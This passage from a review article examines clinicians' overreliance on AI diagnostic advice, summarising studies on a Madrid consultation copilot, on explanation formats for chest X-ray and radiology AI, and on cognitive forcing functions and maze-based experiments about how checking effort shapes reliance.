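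Finally, RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the clinician's first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because nobody can tell whether a person who repeats her first answer is relying on the AI or on herself. This makes sense for isolating the effect of the advice. But a shared mistake can still do harm if it leads a doctor to cancel a test, and her RSR wouldn't reflect it. Ten of the 22 reviewed studies used an older approach that counts such cases as overreliance, and another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

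### The Madrid consultations

Researchers don't need to ask for a first answer if they randomly hide the AI's advice in some consultations. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro did this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026. They tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses and questions the doctor might ask. It ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both already old when the study came out.

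In April and May 2025, 13 family doctors from Madrid's public health service each held 20 spoken consultations from home. A language model played the patients, using 40 cases that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. The AI assistant listened and produced suggestions in all 260 consultations, but the doctors could see them in only 140. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. Three other family doctors, who didn't know which consultations had AI support, judged whether the diagnoses were correct.

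| | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three (adjusted) | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Correct first diagnosis (adjusted) | 47.8% | 57.0% |
| First diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 19 of 47 (40.4%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Average length of consultation | 329 seconds | 364 seconds |

The adjusted figures allow for differences between doctors and between cases. Top-three accuracy was 12.3 points higher with the assistant (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6), which is reasonably good evidence of a benefit. The evidence for first diagnoses was weaker, and the difference could have been due to chance (P=.08).

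The doctors rated the assistant an average of 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.46 for overall satisfaction, even though their consultations took about 11% longer with it. The results on the main measure of accuracy supported their favorable view.

The benefit would probably be smaller in a real clinic. The researchers didn't let doctors in either group look anything up, whereas a family doctor can normally check a guideline or ask a colleague. The cases were also harder than usual. Doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant in the easiest quarter of cases and 43.9 points better in the hardest quarter. That contrast is probably exaggerated, because the researchers classified a case as hard if the doctors without AI had done badly on it, and some of those cases would have looked easier with a different group of doctors.

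### Why the hidden suggestions are the right comparison

When the assistant was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 56.9% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 40.4% of the time if they could not. So not all matches with a visible suggestion are overreliance. A doctor and a language model can make the same mistake independently, for example when a patient's heart attack feels like indigestion.

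Doctors matched 40.4% of the wrong suggestions that were hidden from them. At that rate, they would have matched the visible wrong suggestions in about 21 of the 51 consultations. They did so in 29, so the assistant may account for about 8 of the matches. Agreement alone also overstated the assistant's influence in the invented example, where the clinicians' first diagnoses made it possible to correct for this. In Madrid, randomly hiding suggestions allowed the same correction without requiring doctors to commit to a diagnosis first.

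Researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR with this method, because they don't know what any doctor would have said about the same patient without the assistant. A doctor who matches a wrong suggestion also hasn't always given up a correct diagnosis, since she might otherwise have settled on a different wrong one. Even with random assignment, the two groups aren't perfectly comparable, because visible suggestions could change which questions a doctor asked, and so change the information the assistant received and what it suggested next. This probably didn't matter much, as the assistant was wrong about equally often in the two groups (36% of consultations with visible suggestions and 39% with hidden ones).

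After adjustment, doctors were 17.0 percentage points more likely to match a wrong suggestion if they could see it. The 95% confidence interval ran from -2.7 to 36.8, so the data are compatible with a large amount of overreliance, a little, or none. The P value was .09, which means that if visible suggestions made no difference, a gap at least this big would appear about 9 times in 100. The study was too small to establish or rule out overreliance on the assistant.

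The assistant was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations, and only those could reveal overreliance. By a standard rough calculation, detecting a gap of this size four times out of five would take about 140 such consultations in each group, nearly three times as many as the study had. Researchers will often face this difficulty, because the better the AI is, the more consultations they need to collect enough of its mistakes.

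If every suggestion that wasn't wrong counts as correct, doctors' first diagnoses matched 64% of the correct suggestions when these were hidden and 82% when they were visible. This rise of about 18 points is close to the rise of about 17 points for wrong suggestions, so the doctors appear to have moved towards the assistant by much the same amount whether or not it was right. The researchers didn't test this comparison and the numbers are small, but the pattern fits a general willingness to accept suggestions better than an ability to pick out the good ones.

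### Thirteen ratings for 140 consultations

Each doctor rated the assistant only once, at the end, after using it in 7 to 15 consultations. On average it had been wrong in about 4 of them, so her rating can't be linked to the good or bad advice in any one consultation.

Researchers could check whether the doctors who gave higher ratings also matched more wrong suggestions. But with 13 doctors, about 4 relevant consultations each, and most ratings close together, only a very strong link would show up.

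Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, provided the study's software licence and is one of the three affiliations listed for the authors. The accuracy results have some protection against bias, because the judges didn't know which diagnoses came from consultations with AI support and the researchers made their data and code public. The researchers also reported the possible overreliance prominently, which a company would have little commercial reason to want. The ratings have less protection, because they came from unpaid volunteers who had read a description of the assistant before signing up.

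## Explanations that make advice seem more useful

Many diagnostic tools explain their advice, some with a sentence or two of text and others with a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The hope is that a doctor who can see the AI's reasons will notice bad ones.

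Experiments only partly support that hope. People tend to like written explanations and to follow the advice that comes with them, even when it is wrong. But radiologists in one recent experiment did well with longer, step-by-step explanations.

### How reasons make wrong advice convincing

Suppose an AI reads the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough and suggests pneumonia. If it gives no reasons, the doctor can judge the suggestion only by the X-ray and by what she knows of the tool. If it adds that there is a hazy area at the base of the right lung, it appears to have examined the image as a colleague would. She is likely to take this as a sign of competence before she has checked whether the hazy area is there. Doctors seem to want this kind of sign: in high-risk cases they are unlikely to adopt a language model's conclusion without a visible justification, according to *Do I Trust the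 AI?*

An explanation can strengthen a doctor's belief in a diagnosis. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), three experienced doctors judged diagnoses with and without explanations from a language model, and they agreed significantly more often when the diagnoses came with explanations. Between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors. Three doctors are too few to generalize from, but larger experiments suggest the same effect.

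It makes sense for a clinician to believe a diagnosis more when the explanation gives good reasons for it. But a language model can explain a wrong diagnosis just as fluently, and the explanation may even be true. For example, a hazy area on a chest X-ray could be fluid from a failing heart, even if this patient has a different condition. Unless the clinician can see that something in the explanation is false, she will believe the wrong diagnosis more too. The explanation may then lead her both to rate the tool as more useful and to overrely on it more.

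Most experiments record only whether people saw an explanation and what they decided, so the steps in between are partly inference.

### Four versions of the same AI

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recorded how useful each explanation seemed to participants and whether they got that case right. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mostly from the UK and Romania, who had trained in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

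Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four formats: the AI's suggestion alone, with a saliency map, with text, or with both. The same image classifier made all the suggestions, but participants believed they were using four different AI models. The researchers chose the cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time in every format. If one model seemed more accurate than another, the explanations were the likely reason.

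Afterwards, participants ranked the four models.

| Format | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Text and map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

Text explanations had the best average rank because hardly anyone ranked them last, although slightly more people ranked the combination first. Participants also gave text the highest scores on all five qualities the researchers asked about, including trust and transparency. They judged the model with saliency maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text.

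During the experiment, participants also rated on a 7-point scale, after each X-ray with an explanation, how useful the explanation had been in deciding whether the AI was right or wrong. Text explanations again received the highest ratings.

Across all cases, however, participants were about equally accurate in the four formats. When the AI was wrong, they were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. The 7.3-point gap amounts to about one extra mistake for every 14 wrong suggestions. Participants spent an average of 42.8 seconds on cases with text and 36.0 seconds on cases without any explanation, so they weren't rushing.

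Both comparisons are between kinds of explanation, so they don't show that text is worse than no explanation. The evidence for that comes from a narrower set of cases, in which the AI was wrong but its text contained mostly correct information. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. Some of the differences between formats also stopped being significant once Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

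### Revealing, confusing, misleading and convincing explanations

An AI can give an accurate explanation for a wrong diagnosis, or a poor one for a right diagnosis. In a study by Kayser and colleagues, three radiologists scored every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. The scores don't measure whether an explanation reflected how the AI reached its answer. The researchers split the explanations into a better half and a worse half, and named the four combinations of explanation quality and correct or incorrect diagnosis.

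| | AI is wrong | AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Worse explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| Better explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

In a revealing case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a collapsed area of lung, and its poor explanation helped participants spot the mistake. In a confusing case, it correctly suggested aspiration, the entry of food or fluid into the lungs, but explained it so badly that participants did worse than with no explanation. In a misleading case, it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, but its good explanation led participants to agree. In a convincing case, it correctly suggested pneumonia and gave good reasons.

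Making explanations more accurate may not prevent overreliance, because an explanation can describe an image correctly and still mislead. Blood, pus and fluid can all show up as white patches on an X-ray. If the AI describes the patches correctly but attributes them to the wrong cause, a doctor who checks the description against the image will find that it matches and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

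Participants did best with text and a map together when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. In revealing and convincing cases, they were 6.3 points more accurate with the combination than with no explanation, and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. The combination's benefit in these cases remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Kayser and colleagues think people used the text and map together to judge the advice. For example, a mismatch is easy to see if the text describes the base of the right lung but the map colours the left shoulder.

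The quality of the explanation made less difference when participants saw only text. When the AI's advice was right but its explanation was poor, participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with maps because they were more willing to accept the advice. That willingness would make them less accurate when the advice was wrong. They seem to have responded partly to the presence of a written reason, regardless of its content.

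### What the case-by-case ratings recorded

Participants rated explanations as more useful when they agreed with the AI's advice than when they disagreed. This gap was larger for text explanations, with or without a map, than for maps alone. When participants agreed with wrong advice, they gave higher ratings to explanations that contained more correct information.

Participants still gave higher ratings in cases they got right than in cases they got wrong, and Kayser and colleagues found no significant difference between formats in the strength of this link. Text seems to have raised ratings in general without weakening their link to accuracy. A hospital that chose a format by average ratings would therefore pick text, even though text didn't improve overall accuracy in this experiment. Once the hospital had chosen a format, its clinicians' ratings would be about as useful for identifying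 which cases went well with text as with maps.

Maps were an exception. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated worse maps higher, apparently because a map that made no sense had helped them catch the mistake. They could credit the map for this because the question asked about deciding whether the AI was right *or wrong*. If the researchers had asked only whether the AI was helpful, participants would probably have rated it lower for its bad advice.

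### Measuring belief directly

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, measured how people's beliefs changed between reading the advice and deciding. They gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 written cases each. For each case, students divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Students earned more for putting points on the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of cases.

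About half the students saw only the advice, and the others also saw a reason for it. In one example, the AI recommends a diagnosis because the patient has pain in the lower right abdomen, a high white blood cell count and tenderness at the spot doctors press to check for appendicitis.

In their abstract, Khanna and colleagues report that explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Accuracy here means the share of points a student gave to the correct diagnosis. Their main results table has somewhat larger effects:

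| | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The text beside the table has a third pair of figures, +6.0 and −4.4. All three pairs agree in direction, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

The losses were largest among students who had started with the right diagnosis. Before the AI contradicted them, they gave that diagnosis an average of 79.9 points. After wrong advice, they left 35.7 points on it if the AI gave no reason and 21.3 if it did. The advice alone caused most of the drop, and the explanation added about 14 points to it. Students who had started with the wrong diagnosis gained a similar amount, 13.8 points, when the AI explained a correct one.

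Khanna and colleagues then worked out how accurate students must have thought the AI was. Suppose an AI is right 73% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a student's belief in the suggested diagnosis should become:

**Justified belief = 0.73p ÷ (0.73p + 0.0675(1 − p))**

Here p is her belief in that diagnosis before the advice, and 0.0675 is the 27% error rate divided by four. If she thought all five diagnoses equally likely, p is 0.2 and her justified belief after the advice is 73%. If her belief rises to 88% instead, she is treating the AI as 88% accurate.

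| | Implied accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

When the AI's advice was correct, students who saw explanations overestimated its accuracy by 15.2 points, compared with 10.9 points for students who saw no explanation. The explanations therefore accounted for only 4.3 points of the overestimate. When the advice was wrong, they added 3.4 points.

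The 15.2-point figure may also exaggerate the students' error. A student who checks the AI's reasons against the case and finds that they fit has reason to trust that diagnosis more than the AI's average record would justify. The 6.2-point overestimate for wrong advice is harder to defend.

Some of the extra trust apparently came before students read the reasons. Before each piece of advice appeared, Khanna and colleagues asked students how much they expected to learn from it, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. When the AI turned out to be right, students who were due to get an explanation averaged 0.815 and the others 0.782. The gap was similar but not significant when the AI was wrong. This fits the idea that people take the mere presence of reasons as a sign of competence, although by then students had read explanations for earlier cases.

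Some students saw the AI's probabilities for several diagnoses instead of a single answer. Without explanations, this seems to have made them more careful. After wrong advice, they kept 18.2% of their points on the correct diagnosis, compared with 10.4% among students who saw a single answer. When the AI added reasons to its probabilities, this share fell to 11.6%, though the evidence for this drop is weak.

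Explanations still raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall, because the AI was usually right. If the effects in the main results table applied to other tools, explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would keep the explanations, even though they lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong.

### Earlier experiments with X-rays

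In a 2023 study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, physicians diagnosed patients more accurately when the AI marked the area of the X-ray that its prediction was based on. They also rated the advice as higher quality. The marks improved accuracy when the advice was correct, so the higher ratings were justified.

Later that year, researchers at the University of Michigan published an experiment in *JAMA* that included deliberately bad AI advice. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to work out why patients had respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed about 73% of cases correctly. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a saliency heatmap laid over the X-ray.

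The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps did not help clinicians recover, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

A clinician has to know what a heatmap's colours mean before she can object to them. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so colour on the bones should be revealing in Kayser and colleagues' terms. But she might assume that the map was a bit imprecise, and she would need some knowledge of AI to guess that the model was estimating the patient's age. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, told the University of Michigan that the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

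RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a study comparing two kinds of visual explanation. A local explanation highlights the part of the image that mattered, here with a box around the abnormality. A global explanation shows how the AI works in general, here by displaying a similar image from an earlier patient. In the study, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI.

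When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones, a difference too small to show which kind is safer. They also accepted the AI's advice faster with local explanations, whether or not it was right. The researchers called this "simple trust", which roughly means "reliance without verification". A doctor can check a box on an image quickly by looking only inside it, but the real problem may be elsewhere on the image.

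Physicians did not rate the AI's advice as clearly more useful when it came with a box, so the explanations could change how quickly they accepted the advice without a matching change in how useful they found it.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, typed in diagnoses for 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, an old model by the time the study appeared, each in a different format: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely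 diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's main diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed correct advice | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

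The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the AI's errors.

Spitzer and colleagues' results clearly support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with lists of diagnoses. When the top diagnosis on a list was wrong, radiologists usually adopted it, even though the right one was further down in three of the seven such cases. The researchers suggest that a list of five seems complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth. Text length can't explain the difference, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step reasoning 189.

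Radiologists accepted more correct advice when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it came as a short answer, but they followed wrong advice about as often. That is still a better result than the students in Wuhan achieved. LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where several of the researchers work, stated that both short answers and bare lists can foster misplaced confidence, but the figures show this only for the lists.

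Part of the gain came from the AI's answers being more accurate. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step and on 15 when asked for short answers. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. That check excludes the cases where the format changed whether the AI was right, and reasoning still did better than short answers in a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness. But the first result leaves some doubt about how much the explanations themselves helped.

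The evidence on wrong advice also rests on few cases. The AI made four mistakes with step-by-step reasoning, five with short answers and seven with lists, and some of these mistakes may have been easier to spot than others. The radiologists might also have made some of the same errors without the AI. In all three formats, radiologists using the AI did worse than the AI alone would have done.

### Why the results differ

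| Study | Readers | Explanation | Compared with | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | Doctors and students, not specialist radiologists | Short text | Maps, or text and maps | 6.2 to 7.3 points less accurate |
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | Short text | No explanation | 4.4 to 4.9 points less accurate |
| University of Michigan | Hospital clinicians | Heatmap | No explanation | Heatmaps did not restore accuracy |
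| RSNA | Radiologists and other physicians | Box on the image | Similar image | No clear difference in accuracy |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning | Short answer | Followed about equally often |

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning appears protective compared with a list of five diagnoses, but neutral compared with a short answer. Text explanations appear harmful compared with a saliency map, but the harm is less clear when the comparison is no explanation.

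The explanations also differed in how much they gave readers to check. In the sample from Wuhan, the AI names three symptoms that fit its diagnosis and nothing that counts against it. A student can confirm that the patient has all three without learning whether another disease would explain them better. Step-by-step reasoning contains more claims, and a reader may be able to see that one of them is wrong. If the AI describes a mass as solid and the radiologist sees that it is full of fluid, she can reject every conclusion based on that description.

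A clinician can check an explanation against a scan only if she knows how to read the scan, and only Spitzer and colleagues tested radiologists alone. Students and non-specialists are less able to tell a sound reason from one that merely sounds medical. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that language-model explanations were especially persuasive to non-experts in a 2026 study of skin disease. Expertise seems a likely reason for the better result in radiology, but the type of explanation could equally be the reason, because no experiment here gave students and radiologists the same wrong advice with the same reasoning.

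The task probably matters too, though its effect is less clear. Kayser and colleagues' participants only had to accept or reject the AI's finding. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists had to type in a diagnosis, which may have led them to think through the case. But this also made disagreeing harder, since a radiologist who rejected the AI's answer had to come up with another.

The experiments also differ in whether participants found some formats more useful than others. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists found the AI about equally helpful in all three formats, even though they followed up to 80% of its wrong advice when it gave lists and about 30% when it gave reasoning. Each radiologist had used only one format, as had each physician in the 2024 study of boxes and similar images. Kayser and colleagues' participants had used all four formats in their study and had clear favourites. A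 hospital usually installs only one version of a tool, so its doctors have little to compare it with, and their ratings are unlikely to show that a different format would have misled them less.

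## Mental effort and the designs that users like less

An explanation protects a doctor only if she checks it, and checking takes effort. Suppose an AI suggests an overactive thyroid in a patient who has lost weight and sleeps badly. To check, the doctor has to consider what else could cause the symptoms, go through the blood results and perhaps examine the patient's neck again. That is most of the work she would have done without the AI. If she accepts the suggestion straight away, she avoids this work and will probably find the AI more helpful than if she had checked.

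Saving effort could therefore raise both her rating of the AI and her risk of overreliance. To test this, researchers have varied how much effort a design requires, then looked at people's decisions and their opinions of the design.

### Why people skip the check

Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Experts depend on fast thinking too, since much of their skill lies in recognising patterns. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely think deliberately about each piece of AI advice, and instead follow it based on a general impression of how competent the AI is.

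Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, see overreliance as more of a choice. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it, though not necessarily consciously. In simplified form, a check is worthwhile if:

**chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the mistake > effort of checking**

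If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a three-minute check catches half of its mistakes, a doctor spends an hour on checks for every mistake she catches. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, she spends five hours. A missed cancer matters far more than five hours of work, but she has other patients waiting, and 99 checks out of 100 will turn up nothing. Cutting the check to 30 seconds would reduce the five hours to 50 minutes.

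### Cognitive forcing functions

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think at the moment of decision. The idea was familiar in medicine before anyone applied it to AI: doctors use checklists, pause for a "diagnostic time-out", or make themselves rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions for AI advice:

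- **On demand:** the AI's suggestion and explanation stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- **First answer:** participants made their own decision, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** participants spent 30 seconds looking at a message that the AI was processing the image.

They compared these with two designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of which also gave the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. In a sixth version, participants had no AI.

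The study recruited 199 members of the public online. For each meal photo, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a similar-tasting replacement with less, choosing each from about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and recommended replacing one that contained little carbohydrate.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing function |
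|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance by a quarter, from 64% to 48%, and the three versions didn't differ significantly. But participants who used them still did far worse than people without AI on the cases it got wrong. The benefit was less clear for the full decision, which included the replacement. Agreement with wrong advice on that decision fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

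Accuracy across all meals hardly changed. Since participants did 19 points better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. By a rough calculation from the table, they chose the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the explanation immediately. Forcing functions seem to have reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

### How participants rated the forcing functions

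After using each design, participants rated on a 5-point scale how much they trusted the AI's suggestions, whether they would like to use the system frequently, how difficult they found the task and how complex they found the system. None of these ratings directly measures helpfulness. The rating for frequent use comes closest, since Davis built his usefulness scale to predict use.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Their evidence is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, participants who trusted the system more performed worse, as did those who had a stronger wish to use it, and participants who found the task more difficult were better at picking the right ingredient. All of these correlations were statistically significant.

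The average ratings support the conclusion only weakly. Trust was lower with forcing functions than with immediate explanations (3.72 against 3.91), as was the wish to use the system (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. Participants found the forcing functions more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but the task about equally difficult either way, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they disliked the effort. The correlations could also partly reflect differences between people, since someone who trusts AI in general would rate any design highly and follow more of its wrong advice.

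The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants into a higher and a lower half.

| Immediate explanation → forcing function | Higher need for cognition | Lower need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
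| Trust | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Would like to use it frequently | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

Every change in the higher group was significant, but the lower group improved significantly only in finding the right ingredient. The gap between the groups was wider for the full decision. When the AI was wrong, the higher group's accuracy rose from 2% to 11%. The lower group's rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

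The people who gained more from the forcing functions also liked them less. With immediate explanations, they had followed 77% of the AI's wrong choices, so they can't have been checking the advice very well. Their dislike therefore probably didn't come from being delayed when they would have checked the advice anyway.

It isn't clear that need for cognition also matters among doctors. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, it had no significant influence on trust or reliance. The AI gave a classification without an explanation, which left the dermatologists less to think about.

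### What a task about food can show

The food task gave Buçinca and colleagues control they couldn't have had in a hospital. They knew the best answer for every meal, decided when the AI would be wrong and assigned the designs at random. Their results are therefore good evidence that changing the design can affect how often people follow wrong advice.

The effect may not be the same size in clinics. Participants had nothing at stake except a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch. A doctor is responsible for a patient, which should make her more careful, but she also has less time. If she saw 40 suggestions a day, a 30-second wait for each would add up to 20 minutes.

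The AI's mistakes were also unusually easy to see. If the AI leaves rice off its list of ingredients, anyone who looks at the plate again can notice. But however long the software makes a doctor wait, a second look at a scan may not help her if she doesn't know what an early tumour looks like.

Buçinca and colleagues worry that people will avoid systems with forcing functions, and suggest using the functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Doctors would then lose less time. But the software would have to predict those cases, and if it used the AI's own uncertainty to do so, it would miss the AI's confident mistakes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the Madrid study, proposes the lighter measure of prompting clinicians to consider alternatives before they accept a suggestion.

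### When people value the safer design

Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced overreliance in a way that people seemed to like. Across five studies, 731 online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right in 80% of mazes. Some participants also saw an explanation, either a path highlighted on the maze or a written list of steps such as "left, up, right".

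When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. People who saw the path highlighted could find the error by following it with their eyes, but people who had written steps had to trace them one at a time, which was nearly as much work as solving the maze.

In the largest mazes, participants followed fewer wrong suggestions if they saw a highlighted path than if they saw the suggestion alone. The path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, and written steps didn't help at any size. In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never followed a wrong suggestion. Participants also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

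To find out how much people valued the explanations, Vasconcelos and colleagues offered 76 participants a series of choices. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or 50 for solving it with an explanation too. If a participant took the explanation, the next offer for it fell to 25 credits; if she declined, it rose to 75. After five rounds, the final offer showed roughly how much pay she would give up for the explanation.

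In medium mazes, people gave up 18.6 more credits for a highlighted path than for written steps (95% interval 9.5 to 27.8). They therefore put a higher value on the explanation that had led to less overreliance among other participants in mazes of that size. The difference was worth only about two cents, but a choice that costs money is arguably better evidence of value than a rating on a 5-point scale.

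Doctors rarely get an explanation that proves on its own that the AI is wrong, as a path through a wall does. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows where the AI found evidence, but the doctor must still decide what the evidence means. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that image highlights are less complete than their paths, and that the theory still needs testing on tasks that use them.

### Making acceptance harder or checking easier

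People liked the safer design less in the food experiment but valued it more in the maze experiment. Both results make sense if people prefer designs that take less effort.

| Design | Effort of accepting advice unchecked | Effort of checking it | Likely effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing function | Higher | About the same | Lower |
| Explanation that is quick to verify | About the same | Lower | Higher |
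| Explanation that is as hard to verify as the case itself | About the same | About the same | Higher if it sounds convincing |

Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the food experiment as showing that forcing functions make relying on the AI take more effort. A highlighted path makes the AI's mistakes easier to catch. Both designs can reduce overreliance, but only the highlighted path saves the user work. Many written explanations of diagnoses fit the last row, including those Kayser and colleagues tested. Doctors and students liked those explanations but were no more accurate with them overall.

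A high rating alone therefore doesn't show whether a design made checking easier or made it feel unnecessary. A doctor could sincerely call the software helpful in either case, since it saved her effort.

### Enjoyment and a sense of connection

Forcing people to answer first doesn't always reduce overreliance. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 online participants choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Some saw ordinary reasons for the AI's choice, while others saw a contrastive explanation of why that choice was better than one a person would probably pick, such as running rather than pilates.

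One group had to choose an exercise before seeing a contrastive explanation that responded to their choice. This forcing function did not reduce overreliance. The group followed 59% of the AI's wrong suggestions, compared with 58% among people who saw a contrastive explanation immediately. They also felt less competent, less free in their decisions and less connected to the AI. Perhaps an explanation of why the AI's choice is better than your own is particularly persuasive, or perhaps a poorly chosen exercise is harder to spot than missing rice.

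Across all participants who had AI support, overreliance was higher among those who felt more connected to the AI (r = 0.22) or enjoyed the task more (r = 0.10), and lower among those who felt freer in their decisions (r = −0.15). These links are weak, with the strongest accounting for about 5% of the variation in overreliance.

People who felt connected to the AI were also more accurate overall (r = 0.26). The questions about connection included some about trust, so these participants were probably more accurate because they followed more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. Schemmer and colleagues found much the same with trust in their hotel-review experiment.

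### Who gives an opinion first

For clinicians, the most practical forcing function is to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnoses.

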